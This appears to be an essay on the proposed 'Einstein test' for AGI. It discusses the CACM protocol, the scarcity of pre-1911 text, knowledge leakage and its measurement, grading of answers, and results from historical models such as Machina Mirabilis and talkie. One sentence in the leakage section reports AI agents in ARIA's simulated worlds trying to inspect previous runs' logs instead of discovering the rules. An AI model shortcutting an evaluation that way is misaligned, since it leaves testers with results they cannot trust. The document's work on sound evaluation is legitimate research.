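A system whose weights stay fixed after training could take the Einstein test in one long run, using notes to keep track of its work, but the next day it would retain no memory of that work unless someone gave it the notes. It might also derive the field equations and then get a simple sum wrong. Hassabis said in The Tribune's *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans, says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026) that a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness". Premise 4 is therefore false by his own standards.

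The best defence of Hassabis's test is that creativity will be the last ability to arrive. If so, a system that can do what Einstein did will already be able to learn, plan and do arithmetic reliably, and testers need to check only for creativity. In Bengaluru, Hassabis said that scientific taste was probably the hardest thing for machines. He also said that people develop great taste "through doing" as well as through passive learning, and that machines would probably need to do "active experimentation" as graduate students do. If that is right, a system with taste must have learned from its own experience, so a pass would also be some evidence of continual learning.

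Jaggedness weakens this defence. Machines do not acquire abilities in the order people do, as GPT-5's uneven scores from Hendrycks and colleagues showed, so there is little reason to expect Einstein's creativity to come last just because it is rare in people. A developer could also build a specialist system to pass the test. AlphaFold, which cannot write a sentence, solved a problem that had occupied biologists for fifty years.

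A pass would also not directly show that the system a company would want to call an AGI could do the same. That system is the company's latest model, which cannot take the test because its training data covers general relativity. The test needs a model whose knowledge stops at 1911, and nobody would want to use that model as a general assistant because it would lack any information about antibiotics or computers. If the company built both models in the same way, the 1911 model's success would be good but indirect evidence about the latest one. The evidence would be weaker if the developers had adjusted the 1911 model's design or training to suit the task.

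General relativity is also unusual because its discovery needed so little data. *The Industrialization of Research* lists it with other great changes in science, including the double helix and plate tectonics. James Watson and Francis Crick relied on X-ray images of DNA, and geologists accepted plate tectonics only after ships had surveyed the ocean floor. Reasoning from earlier books could not have replaced those measurements. A system that rediscovered general relativity might therefore be a superb theorist but not know which experiment to do next.

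One remedy is to test a system on many discoveries, but history has a limited number of this size. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether they can invent simple theories of them. Testers could create hundreds of these worlds, so recall and luck would be poor explanations for success. But somebody has to write the laws, and a system might learn what sort of law programmers tend to invent, which would not help it much with nature.

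### Failing while being intelligent

Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail the Einstein test. Abraham and Nordström, professional physicists working on this problem, in effect failed it, and nobody doubts that they had general intelligence. If the standard for AGI is a typical adult, a system's failure shows nothing about whether it meets that standard.

Hassabis can avoid this problem by using his broadest reading of the definition, which covers everything human brains have ever done. But the same reasoning would also rule out a system that couldn't compose like Mozart, so physics would no longer be special.

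Some of Hassabis's colleagues seem to set a lower bar for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, treats the version of the test that Hassabis described in 2025 as a test for artificial superintelligence. On that view, a system could be an AGI for years before it passed. This use of the test is a little strange, because the report informally describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, while the test is based on the work of one person who had some help.

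Hassabis's appeal to the brain's architecture also limits what he can conclude from a failure. Abraham's brain had the same basic architecture as Einstein's, so his failure did not show that a brain with that architecture could not make the discovery. Similarly, one failed run would not show that a particular kind of neural network could never make it. To show that, researchers would need many failures by systems of that kind, with different training and prompts.

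A system could also fail for reasons that have little to do with creativity. The text that survives from before 1911 may be too little to train a modern network, or the examiners may word the problem badly. The system might even reason well and come to the wrong conclusion. If it proposed Nordström's theory in 1911, explained why all bodies fall alike and admitted that Mercury's orbit remained unexplained, it would have failed to find general relativity but invented a respectable theory of gravity that nobody had published. Examiners who recorded only "pass" or "fail" would lose that information.

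*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* considers systems that rediscover old theories or find the laws of artificial worlds, but produce nothing comparable about the real one. It suggests that the remaining laws of physics may be too complex to find or too hard to test by experiment, so humans might not find them either. That could not explain a failure on the 1911 test, because Einstein found general relativity and astronomers tested it. Such a failure would be most informative if the system had already found hidden laws in artificial worlds using no more text and data than the record up to 1911 contains. It would then be hard to blame a shortage of material, and researchers could look at which of Einstein's steps the system had failed to make.

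## How the test could be run

Hassabis's proposal gives only a date and a theory, so anyone who wanted to run the test would have to work out the rest. The most detailed instructions so far are the CACM protocol, which David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026. The protocol is two pages long and leaves most technical details to a future committee. Researchers who train language models only on old text have found it hard to collect enough of it and to keep later knowledge out.

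### The CACM protocol

Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen and assembles a dataset of everything known before that breakthrough. The system trains on this dataset and may consult it again during the test. Its only other source of outside knowledge is simulations of the physical world, which it gets if it has a real or virtual body.

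The testers then tell the system which problems to work on. The testers have to describe what puzzled scientists at the time without pointing to facts whose importance is clear only in hindsight, and such facts are easy to include by mistake. For special relativity, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a consequence of the theory. Few physicists had thought of it before 1905, and nobody measured it until 1938. Asking the system to explain it would reveal that observers can disagree about time, which was perhaps the hardest idea for Einstein to accept.

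While the system works, a team of experts acts as its research assistant. If it requests the result of an experiment that people had done or could have done at the time, the team supplies the data. If the experiment was beyond the technology of the period, the team says so, and the system may design another method. The run ends when the system reports success, keeps giving a wrong answer or stops without an answer. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it.

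With a 1911 cutoff, the rule about experiments would let the system obtain a major clue that Einstein never had while he was working on the theory. A system that had read his 1911 paper could request the starlight measurement he wanted, since astronomers could have made it with the equipment of the time, given an eclipse and clear skies. The experts would have to report a deflection about twice what the paper predicts. That result would show that the 1911 calculation had left something out, and the system could use it to reject both Nordström's theory and the *Entwurf* theory.

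Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues also propose a forward-looking version. A system, ideally one that had already reproduced historical breakthroughs, would receive all current knowledge and try to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. They expect this to take much more time and money. For both versions they leave open how long a system may run, who selects the experts, and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce to pass.

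Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld claimed more in their January 2025 preprint, where they thought a pass would strongly indicate that machine superintelligence was possible. In the published version, written with Harel and Stone, they claim only to assess whether AI can produce transformative science. That is easier to defend, because a system that reproduces a great discovery has more or less shown that ability, even if it lacks others. In the preprint, they also limited the test to physics and mathematics, where examiners can check whether two theories are equivalent. In the published version they mention evolution as well, although it is hard to say what would be formally equivalent to *On the Origin of Species*.

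The preprint gives better guidance than the published version on experiments and partial success. It would let testers refuse an experiment that cost far more than the original discovery required. They could probably refuse an eclipse expedition, since Einstein developed his theory without one. The preprint also suggests measuring how close a system comes, for example by comparing the orbit its theory predicts with the real one, whereas the published version recognises only success and failure. The preprint's condition that the system should not suspect a specific answer exists is hard to meet, because an instruction to find a new theory of gravity suggests that there is one.

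### Is there enough old text?

Developers measure training text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk on models trained on past text, Owain Evans says a modern model needs perhaps 50 trillion words of training text.

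Four recent projects show how much less text there is from the past. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) used English text up to the end of 1930. Kocur (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) collected Polish text from 1800 to 1918, and Liu (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026) collected classical Chinese text from before 1840.

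| Model | Cutoff | Language | Training text (tokens) | Size of largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | Classical Chinese | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | English | 54 billion | 7 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | Polish | 6.7 billion | 0.3 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | English | 260 billion | 13 billion |

All four together are less than 1% the size of Qwen3's training text, and some of their text is too recent for a 1911 cutoff. The amount of text also limits the size of the model. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter, or adjustable number, so 54 billion tokens would support a model of under 3 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues built a larger one by training on their text about 2.6 times.

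More old text exists than anyone has yet used. Kocur used all the Polish items from the period in the Internet Archive, but could not get text from the Polish national library's digital collection while building the corpus, and left out HathiTrust, a large American archive, because it restricts bulk access. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would remove two decades of that text, and the original ChatGPT often got school algebra wrong.

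Most of this text has little to do with gravity. Einstein wrote his 1907 review and 1911 paper in German, Minkowski also wrote in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published their calculus in French. An English-only model like TypewriterLM would lack most of the physics and mathematics the task requires. The testers would need the originals, because knowledge of what the ideas led to might influence the wording of a modern translation, whether human or machine.

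They would also need to transcribe the originals well. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns scanned pages into text, makes many mistakes on old print. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary OCR text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. But some filters that are sensible for getting readable prose would probably delete many equations and tables of planetary positions. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with many capital letters or symbols, and Kocur dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, which held 52% of all the digits in the text.

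Evans suggests making up the shortage with synthetic text. Developers would train a weak model on clean old documents, have it paraphrase and rearrange them, and then train a better model on the results. This should keep out later knowledge, but it adds no new facts, and the weak model would probably garble the calculus of Ricci and Levi-Civita. A modern model could paraphrase the calculus far better, but it was trained on text about general relativity, which could leak into its paraphrases.

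Exercises written by a computer program seem more promising. Recent models get much of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and a program could generate any number of calculus and mechanics problems that a student in 1911 might have attempted. The testers would still have to review the choice of topics, because an emphasis on curved four-dimensional spaces would hint at general relativity.

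A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need none of this. By a common estimate, children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and TypewriterLM's training text contains about 400 times as many. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld use a similar comparison to defend a historical test, but they concede that an AI might fail it and still produce great insights from today's larger datasets.

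Cost is another limit. Evans estimates that training a state-of-the-art model costs more than $200 million, and under the CACM protocol, testing each new breakthrough would require another training run. He suggests instead training a single model on text in chronological order and saving copies along the way. A copy saved at the end of 1904 could attempt special relativity, while the original continued to 1911 and attempted general relativity. These models might be slightly worse, because the order of the text affects what they learn.

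### How later knowledge gets in

Leakage is any knowledge from after the cutoff that reaches the model. Misdated documents are a common source. Harvard's catalogue sometimes dates a journal volume by the year the series began, so later volumes passed Luo and colleagues' date filter. TypewriterLM has a 1913 cutoff but could produce the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because its training text included a late volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a congressional journal that started in 1789. The same error would ruin an Einstein test if it let in a 1916 volume of *Annalen der Physik*, a physics journal that began in 1799, because Einstein published his full account of general relativity there that year.

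Editors also add new material to old works. Liu found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one Chinese medical classic, and a modern edition of Riemann's lecture on curved space would very likely mention Einstein in its introduction. Levine and colleagues report that modern AI-based OCR is more accurate than the older kind but sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

Modern knowledge can also enter through further training. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an early version spoke in lists, a habit of modern chatbots. Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach, building TypewriterLM's sample answers entirely from words in a historical passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They used modern AI to write some of the questions, which people then checked, and to select the best examples.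 Their approach greatly reduces the risk, but a selector that knows modern physics could still prefer answers that point toward later discoveries.

Evans thinks zero leakage is impossible because of what he calls "a shadow of the future". People keep and copy the documents that turn out to matter, so even a perfectly dated archive reflects later judgement. For example, a 1911 collection with a lot of Riemann and Minkowski and little on the ether would steer a model towards general relativity.

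The system may look for the answer during the test. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, ran AI agents in simulated worlds whose rules they had to discover. In early runs, when old logs were visible, the agents sometimes tried to inspect previous attempts instead of working out the rules. Testers would have to cut the system off from the internet and from other runs. They should also check its software, since some algebra programs have a built-in function for the Einstein tensor, the left side of the field equations.

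### Measuring leakage

Luo and colleagues took 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and first measured how improbable the model found a description of each one. This is its surprisal, in bits per byte:

surprisal = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token in the description, given the text before it, Σ means the sum over all tokens, and B is the description's length in bytes, with one byte per English letter. Each additional bit halves the probability. TypewriterLM's surprisal averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. That difference makes a 60-letter description of a later event about four million times less probable. A modern model, Meta's Llama 3.1, showed no such rise after 1913.

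This is good evidence that TypewriterLM has learned little about the years after 1913, but Luo and colleagues warn that it does not rule out leakage. An average over more than a thousand events would hardly change if the model had read detailed accounts of three of them.

They then asked the model directly what it knew about 1,744 of the events, all of which a modern Google model could identify. A strict pass required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. One version of TypewriterLM passed for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. When the year was not required, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%.

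The low scores for later events may understate how much leaked into the model's training, because the model also failed to recall most of the earlier events. On the looser standard, it recalled 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones. If it recalls leaked events as readily as earlier ones, these figures suggest that about 3% of the later events had leaked, five times the share it recalled. On the same standard, Talkie recalled more than half of the events before its own cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. 张 reports that Talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Luo and colleagues, who name the Einstein test as a use that needs leak-free models, expect leakage to get worse as historical models get larger.

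Liu had a harder dating problem, since many digital copies of classical Chinese books carry no dates. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu then had an AI model re-date 9,643 books from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and opening characters, and wrote rules to delete suspicious paragraphs. A search for other signs of later text, which the rules did not use, still found at least four whole books that were probably too late, and notes by Japanese editors from as late as 1928.

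Liu tested the resulting model, Lüshi-1840, on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, which covers events year by year from before the cutoff to after it. Some passages are harder for any model to predict, so Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal by that of a modern model on the same text. The result was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase of 38%. Four other modern models showed almost no increase. When Liu added later court records to the training text of a smaller model, its increase fell from 33% to 16%, and its results began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

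Liu's method therefore responds to what a model has read, but it measures how well the training text covers each period and cannot identify an exact cutoff year. It also failed to reveal late material that Liu already knew was in the training text. Small leaks are the ones that matter for Hassabis's test. After Kocur's careful audit of the Polish collection, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the text was still possibly too late. Even 0.04% of TypewriterLM's training text would be about 22 million tokens, hundreds of times the length of Einstein's 1916 account.

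To check specifically for leaked physics, testers could ask the system who photographed the eclipse of 1919 from the island of Príncipe. The answer is Arthur Eddington, and a system limited to what was known in 1911 could not work that out, however well it understood gravity. A correct answer would show leakage, though a wrong one would not prove that the text was clean. Asking about curved spacetime would be a worse check, because a system that found the idea plausible might have read about it or might simply be good at physics.

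### Marking the answer

Marking is difficult even when the correct answers are already known. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-marked six widely used physics tests for AI. Of 250 answers marked wrong, only 12 contained real physics errors. The rest were marked wrong because of faults such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers. After the researchers fixed the questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%. A new theory of gravity written in an AI's own notation would be much harder to mark than a test question.

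The CACM standard of formal equivalence helps here because it does not require Einstein's words or pictures. In a version of general relativity called teleparallel gravity, spacetime has no curvature, and gravity appears as a kind of twisting called torsion. Its equations for how matter moves and how gravity arises are equivalent to Einstein's. A mathematician who worked through them would therefore pass an answer in this form, even though an examiner looking for the phrase "curved spacetime" would fail it.

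Comparing predictions is easier but less decisive. Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory in 1961 with an adjustable constant, and a large enough value brings its predictions for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight as close to Einstein's as desired. Examiners would therefore have to compare the equations as well. A system could also pass by producing a theory that supersedes general relativity, but examiners could hardly ever use this criterion. Such a theory would be a great discovery in its own right, and physicists might need decades of experiments to confirm it.

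Partly correct answers are the hardest to score. When Einstein calculated Mercury's orbit on 18 November 1915, his equations were right for empty space but still wrong in general inside matter. Under a strict reading of the CACM protocol, a system that got only as far as those equations would fail, as would one that proposed only that falling bodies are weightless.

A better scheme would give separate marks for describing gravity with the metric tensor, for the law of motion, for the equations in empty space and for the equations with matter. The committee would have to decide before the run how many of these the system must get right to be credited with general relativity. It could also mix the system's answer with the theories of Abraham, Nordström and Einstein, rewritten in similar notation, and have physicists mark them all without knowing where each came from. If the physicists failed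 Einstein's final theory, the marking scheme would need revising.

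## What models trained on old text have done

By early December 2026 no language model seems to have passed any version of the Einstein test. Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, came closest to running the test, with a small model called Machina Mirabilis that he trained on text from before 1900. Nick Levine and colleagues built a larger model, talkie, whose knowledge is supposed to stop at the end of 1930, but tested it mostly on other things. A third group used ordinary modern models and disguised the discoveries instead.

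### Machina Mirabilis

Hla's model dates from spring 2026. Its name is Latin for "wonderful machine" and probably alludes to 1905, Einstein's *annus mirabilis*, or year of wonders. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text. Hla wanted to see whether the model could arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* cites the project as an attempt at Hassabis's 1911 test, but the model's cutoff is more than ten years earlier, which makes the task much harder. The model could not have read Einstein's papers of 1905 and 1907, Minkowski's geometry, or Max Planck's work of December 1900, which introduced the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts. Hla made up for some of this in his prompts. According to 张's account of a 2026 *Nature* feature by Philip Ball, the prompts described effects that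 physicists could observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, and supplied the elevator thought experiment.

In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light might be expected to knock them out with more energy, but it only knocks out more of them, and their energy depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, now called photons:

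E = hf − W

Here hf is the energy of one packet of light, the light's frequency f multiplied by Planck's constant h. W is the energy an electron needs to leave the metal, and E is the most it can have left afterwards. A packet of ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 250 nanometres has about 5.0 electronvolts (eV) of energy. An electron needs about 4.3 eV to leave zinc, so it can escape with up to 0.7 eV. A packet of red light has only 1.8 eV, so red light frees no electrons from zinc, however bright it is.

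The best answer 张 reports from Machina Mirabilis was that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses. 张 thinks this comes close to Einstein's idea. It does have light arriving in pieces, but it lacks the link between energy and frequency that made Einstein's version testable. The model could also have picked up almost the same wording from Victorian physics. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes argued that the newly discovered X-rays were a long succession of independent pulses in the ether.

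These flashes led to nothing further. The model usually failed, writing plausible physics in the style of its old books without grasping how the phenomena were related. 张 summarizes the teams' results as showing that AI is still a considerable distance from a breakthrough like Einstein's. An occasional good sentence among many bad ones is also roughly what guessing would produce, and only a reader who already knew about photons would have picked this one out.

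The elevator prompt revealed more of the answer than the photoelectric one. It describes a closed cabin in which a passenger cannot tell gravity from acceleration. This is Einstein's own argument rather than an observation from before 1900, and it is arranged so that the conclusion is easy to see. Answering "gravity and acceleration are equivalent" would have shown that the model followed the argument, a respectable result for a model of this size, but the idea would still have been Einstein's. The model was unlikely to derive the rest of general relativity anyway, since a model trained only on text from before 1900 would first have had to invent special relativity.

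### How capable is Hla's model?

A newly trained language model only continues text, so Hla also had to teach his to answer questions. Luo and colleagues, who tested it under the name GPT-1900, report that it learned from answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models were trained on text about photons and curved spacetime, so a good answer from GPT-1900 would need checking for modern influence.

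Checks by Luo and colleagues suggest that their model knows almost nothing about history after its cutoff. On their looser standard, it recalled 13.5% of historical events from before the cutoff and 0.2% of the 1,246 later ones, which is two or three events. The model's general ability is a bigger problem than any knowledge of later events.

Several historical models were tested on a set of multiple-choice science questions from American schools. Each model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25%. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 were included for comparison.

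| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% |
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
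| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Machina Mirabilis did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of the questions may assume knowledge or phrasing from after 1900, which would make the test a little unfair, but they are questions for schoolchildren. The model also followed only about 15% of instructions that a computer can check automatically, under strict scoring, compared with about 23% for talkie. A model like this may fail to discover relativity simply because it didn't understand the prompt.

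TypewriterLM is a better match for Hassabis's proposal, since its 1913 cutoff is only two years later than his. Luo and colleagues report experiments with it on language, recall and leakage, but none on new physics. Its training text would not have helped much with physics, because papers from the Royal Society, the only collection in it devoted to scientific research, make up just 0.13% of the total, though Harvard's books must include some science too.

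### talkie, the model from 1930

Levine and colleagues quote Hassabis's question about 1911 in their announcement of talkie, but talkie cannot be used to answer it. The eclipse results of 1919 made general relativity front-page news, and talkie's training text includes newspapers and scientific journals up to the end of 1930, so that text almost certainly covers the theory. Talkie could only rediscover something later. Levine and colleagues give three examples of possible tests for such models: Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, the 1936 paper in which Turing described his machine, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. They report no attempt at any of them.

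They measured how well talkie predicts historical events. They took nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", calculated how improbable each one was under the model, in bits per byte of text, and averaged the results by decade. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable than those of earlier events. The increase was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

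The rise is expected for a model that has not read about those decades, but it is little evidence about foresight. A description of a satellite launch might score as improbable because satellites were unlikely given talkie's training text or because the sentence contains unfamiliar words. Liu found a warning sign of this problem in the experiments on classical Chinese, where a version of GPT-2 whose training text included the test history still showed a 9% rise for the later years. A better test of forecasting would pair each real event with an invented one that sounded equally novel, and check which the model rated as more likely.

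Talkie also knows some things that happened after its training cutoff. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It said he served from 1933 to 1937, which was only his first term, so the leaked source may have been a book from about 1936. The 13-billion-parameter version also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and 张 reports correct answers to questions about the 1950s. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to keep out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. A description of a photocopier or a digital computer from talkie therefore wouldn't be good evidence that it had invented one, because it might have learned about the device from a leaked document.

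Levine and colleagues' programming experiment comes closer to a test of new ability. Python did not exist in 1930, so a model whose training text ends that year has to learn it from the prompt. They showed a series of historical models a few randomly chosen Python functions, then asked the models to write new ones for a standard set of exercises. They counted an exercise as solved if the model would get it right at least once in 100 attempts.

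That rule is generous, since a 1% chance of success on each attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts. It suits programming better than physics, because a computer can run each program and pick out the correct one, whereas nobody in 1911 could have tested a theory of gravity overnight.

Even so, the historical models did far worse than models trained on the web. Their correct programs were all either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt gave a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts allowed, talkie was also fairly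 likely to flip the sign by accident. The scores also rose slowly but steadily as the models got bigger, which is a more useful finding.

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but on text from the web. The twin did better on average. When the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved, and the two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from bad transcriptions and the mix of subjects in old books.

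In April, talkie's developers planned a summer release of a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study human thought, still listed talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### Disguising the discovery

Training a model on old text is expensive and produces a weak model, but telling a strong modern model to ignore later knowledge is not a reliable substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that later knowledge still affects the answers of a current model instructed to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date, especially when the question and the later event are linked only causally. For example, a model asked in this way about the prospects for gravity research in 1911 might avoid the word "relativity" but still favour a geometric approach.

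Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tried disguising the question instead. Their NeurIPS 2025 abstract for *AInstein* describes rewriting landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles, without technical terms, and asking models to reconstruct the solutions. The full study's main test, however, uses 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, rather than landmark discoveries in physics.

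One language model reads the abstract of a paper and writes a statement of the problem that leaves out the solution. A second model, the solver, sees only that statement and proposes a method without searching the internet. It criticises and revises its own draft up to 20 times before a separate model accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, the solver starts again using the criticism, for up to 20 rounds. Most runs were much shorter, with a median of five or six model calls in total.

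A language model then judges each proposal. A proposal succeeds if it is feasible and would solve the problem, and it counts as a rediscovery if it also matches the method in the published paper. The best solver was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. It succeeded on 70% to 79% of the problems and rediscovered the published method on 14% to 19%. The other two solvers, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B, succeeded on 31% to 51% and, in the main comparison, rediscovered the method on 6% to 8%. GPT-OSS-120B was also the main judge and might have favoured its own work, but it kept its lead when Qwen judged instead.

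Twenty AI researchers also compared the models' proposals with those published in newer papers, which the models could not have read. The researchers did not know which proposals came from the models. Excluding ties, they preferred the models' proposals 73.5% of the time for solving the problem and 65.2% of the time for originality, and saw no clear difference in feasibility. They agreed only weakly with one another, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody built any of the proposed systems, so the researchers may have preferred some proposals that sounded good but would not work.

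Mishra and colleagues infer from the high success rate and low rediscovery rate that the models were solving problems rather than recalling solutions. That is plausible, but it would be a bad sign for the Einstein test, where only the matching answer counts. A machine-learning problem may have dozens of workable solutions, but only one solution to the gravity problem of 1911 turned out to be right. By the paper's measures, a plausible alternative such as Nordström's would have counted as a success but not as a rediscovery.

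One of their problems called for a memory system for hierarchical data. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B both proposed moving a known type of memory network from ordinary space into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry well suited to branching trees. This was the published solution. It sounds a bit like Einstein's step from flat to curved spacetime, but the models only had to apply a known technique to a new case, because machine-learning researchers had been using hyperbolic space for hierarchies since about 2017.

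In another example, the task was to speed up AI agents that work one step at a time. The published solution borrowed an idea from computer processors, which predict the next instruction and start executing it before confirming that it is needed. Both models instead suggested ordinary improvements, such as storing results for reuse. Mishra and colleagues think models generally do well inside a familiar field and fail when the solution has to come from another, but three worked examples cannot establish how common this is. If they are right, it matters for general relativity, because in 1912 Einstein described falling bodies with a theory that geometers had developed for other reasons.

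### Can relativity be disguised?

Disguise works only if the model fails to recognise the original. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026), a paper on evaluating scientific discovery, tested this with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. From each pair of rival explanations, the model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing account. Three pairs came from history, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether theory, and two were made up. Each pair appeared 12 times in each of three forms: with its real names, with every name replaced, and with every name replaced and the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data removed.

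| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| **All 60 trials** | **87%** | **48%** | **53%** |

With the names gone, the model did no better overall than tossing a coin. Relativity was the exception. The model got it right all 12 times in every form, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* attributes this to a piece of algebra that survives any change of names:

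(1 − v²)<sup>−1/2</sup>

This is the factor by which a moving clock runs slow, where v is the clock's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the factor is 1.15. Calling the speed q instead of v hardly matters, because the expression is standard in relativity textbooks.

Real names also helped the model with the invented episodes, which it could not have read about, raising its score from 25% to 83%. The fall in the other scores therefore does not show that the model had merely been recalling history. Names convey meaning, so removing them to disguise a problem also makes it harder to understand. A low score on a disguised discovery might mean that the model could not recognise the answer or that it could not understand the question.

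General relativity would be at least as hard to hide. A puzzle about an unseen influence that makes an orbit turn by an extra 43 units a century would reveal it, as would any accurate version of the falling man or the elevator. Changing the numbers would help disguise the Mercury problem, but removing every clue would leave a different problem from the one Einstein solved. For famous discoveries, withholding later text from training is still the better method, although the models it has produced so far are weak. Disguise is more useful for obscure results that a model has probably seen at most once or twice.

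### What a small model's failure implies

Machina Mirabilis's failure is almost no evidence about whether language models can, in principle, make discoveries like Einstein's. A model with 3.3 billion parameters that guesses at school science would almost certainly fail either way. A clean pass would have been very surprising and would have changed many people's minds.

A control would have made the experiment more informative. Ranke-4B, a family of historical models from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, has versions with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. The later versions were presumably trained on text about general relativity. If they could not explain it, the 1913 version's failure to produce the theory would show nothing about its creativity, because a model too weak to explain a theory in its training data is surely too weak to invent one. The failure would be more informative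 if the later versions could explain the theory well. Talkie and its modern twin could provide a similar check.

Training a bigger model, the obvious next step, may not be enough on its own. Qwen3-4B has less than a third of talkie's parameters but did far better on the school science questions, having trained on more than a hundred times as much text. On a test of everyday common sense, however, Luo and colleagues found that Qwen's lead nearly vanished once they had the questions rewritten in old-fashioned prose, with Qwen scoring 54.0% and talkie 52.3%. A model can evidently learn a good deal about ordinary life from old text. It is less clear whether it can learn enough physics, and the supply of old text is fixed.

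The AI systems that proved major theorems in 2026 learned from modern mathematics, including a century of work that builds on Riemann and Einstein. Their success shows that large models can reason far better than talkie, but not that an equally large model would reason as well if it were trained only on text published by 1911. Nobody has trained such a model.

Researchers could learn more by training a series of increasingly large models on the same old text and grading them on partial steps rather than the whole theory. They could start with text written up to the end of 1906 and ask the models only what follows from the fact that all bodies fall alike. If the larger models mastered school physics that the smaller ones failed, but still never suggested that a falling man feels no weight, that failure would begin to count against language models in general.

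## Whether present AI can make such a leap

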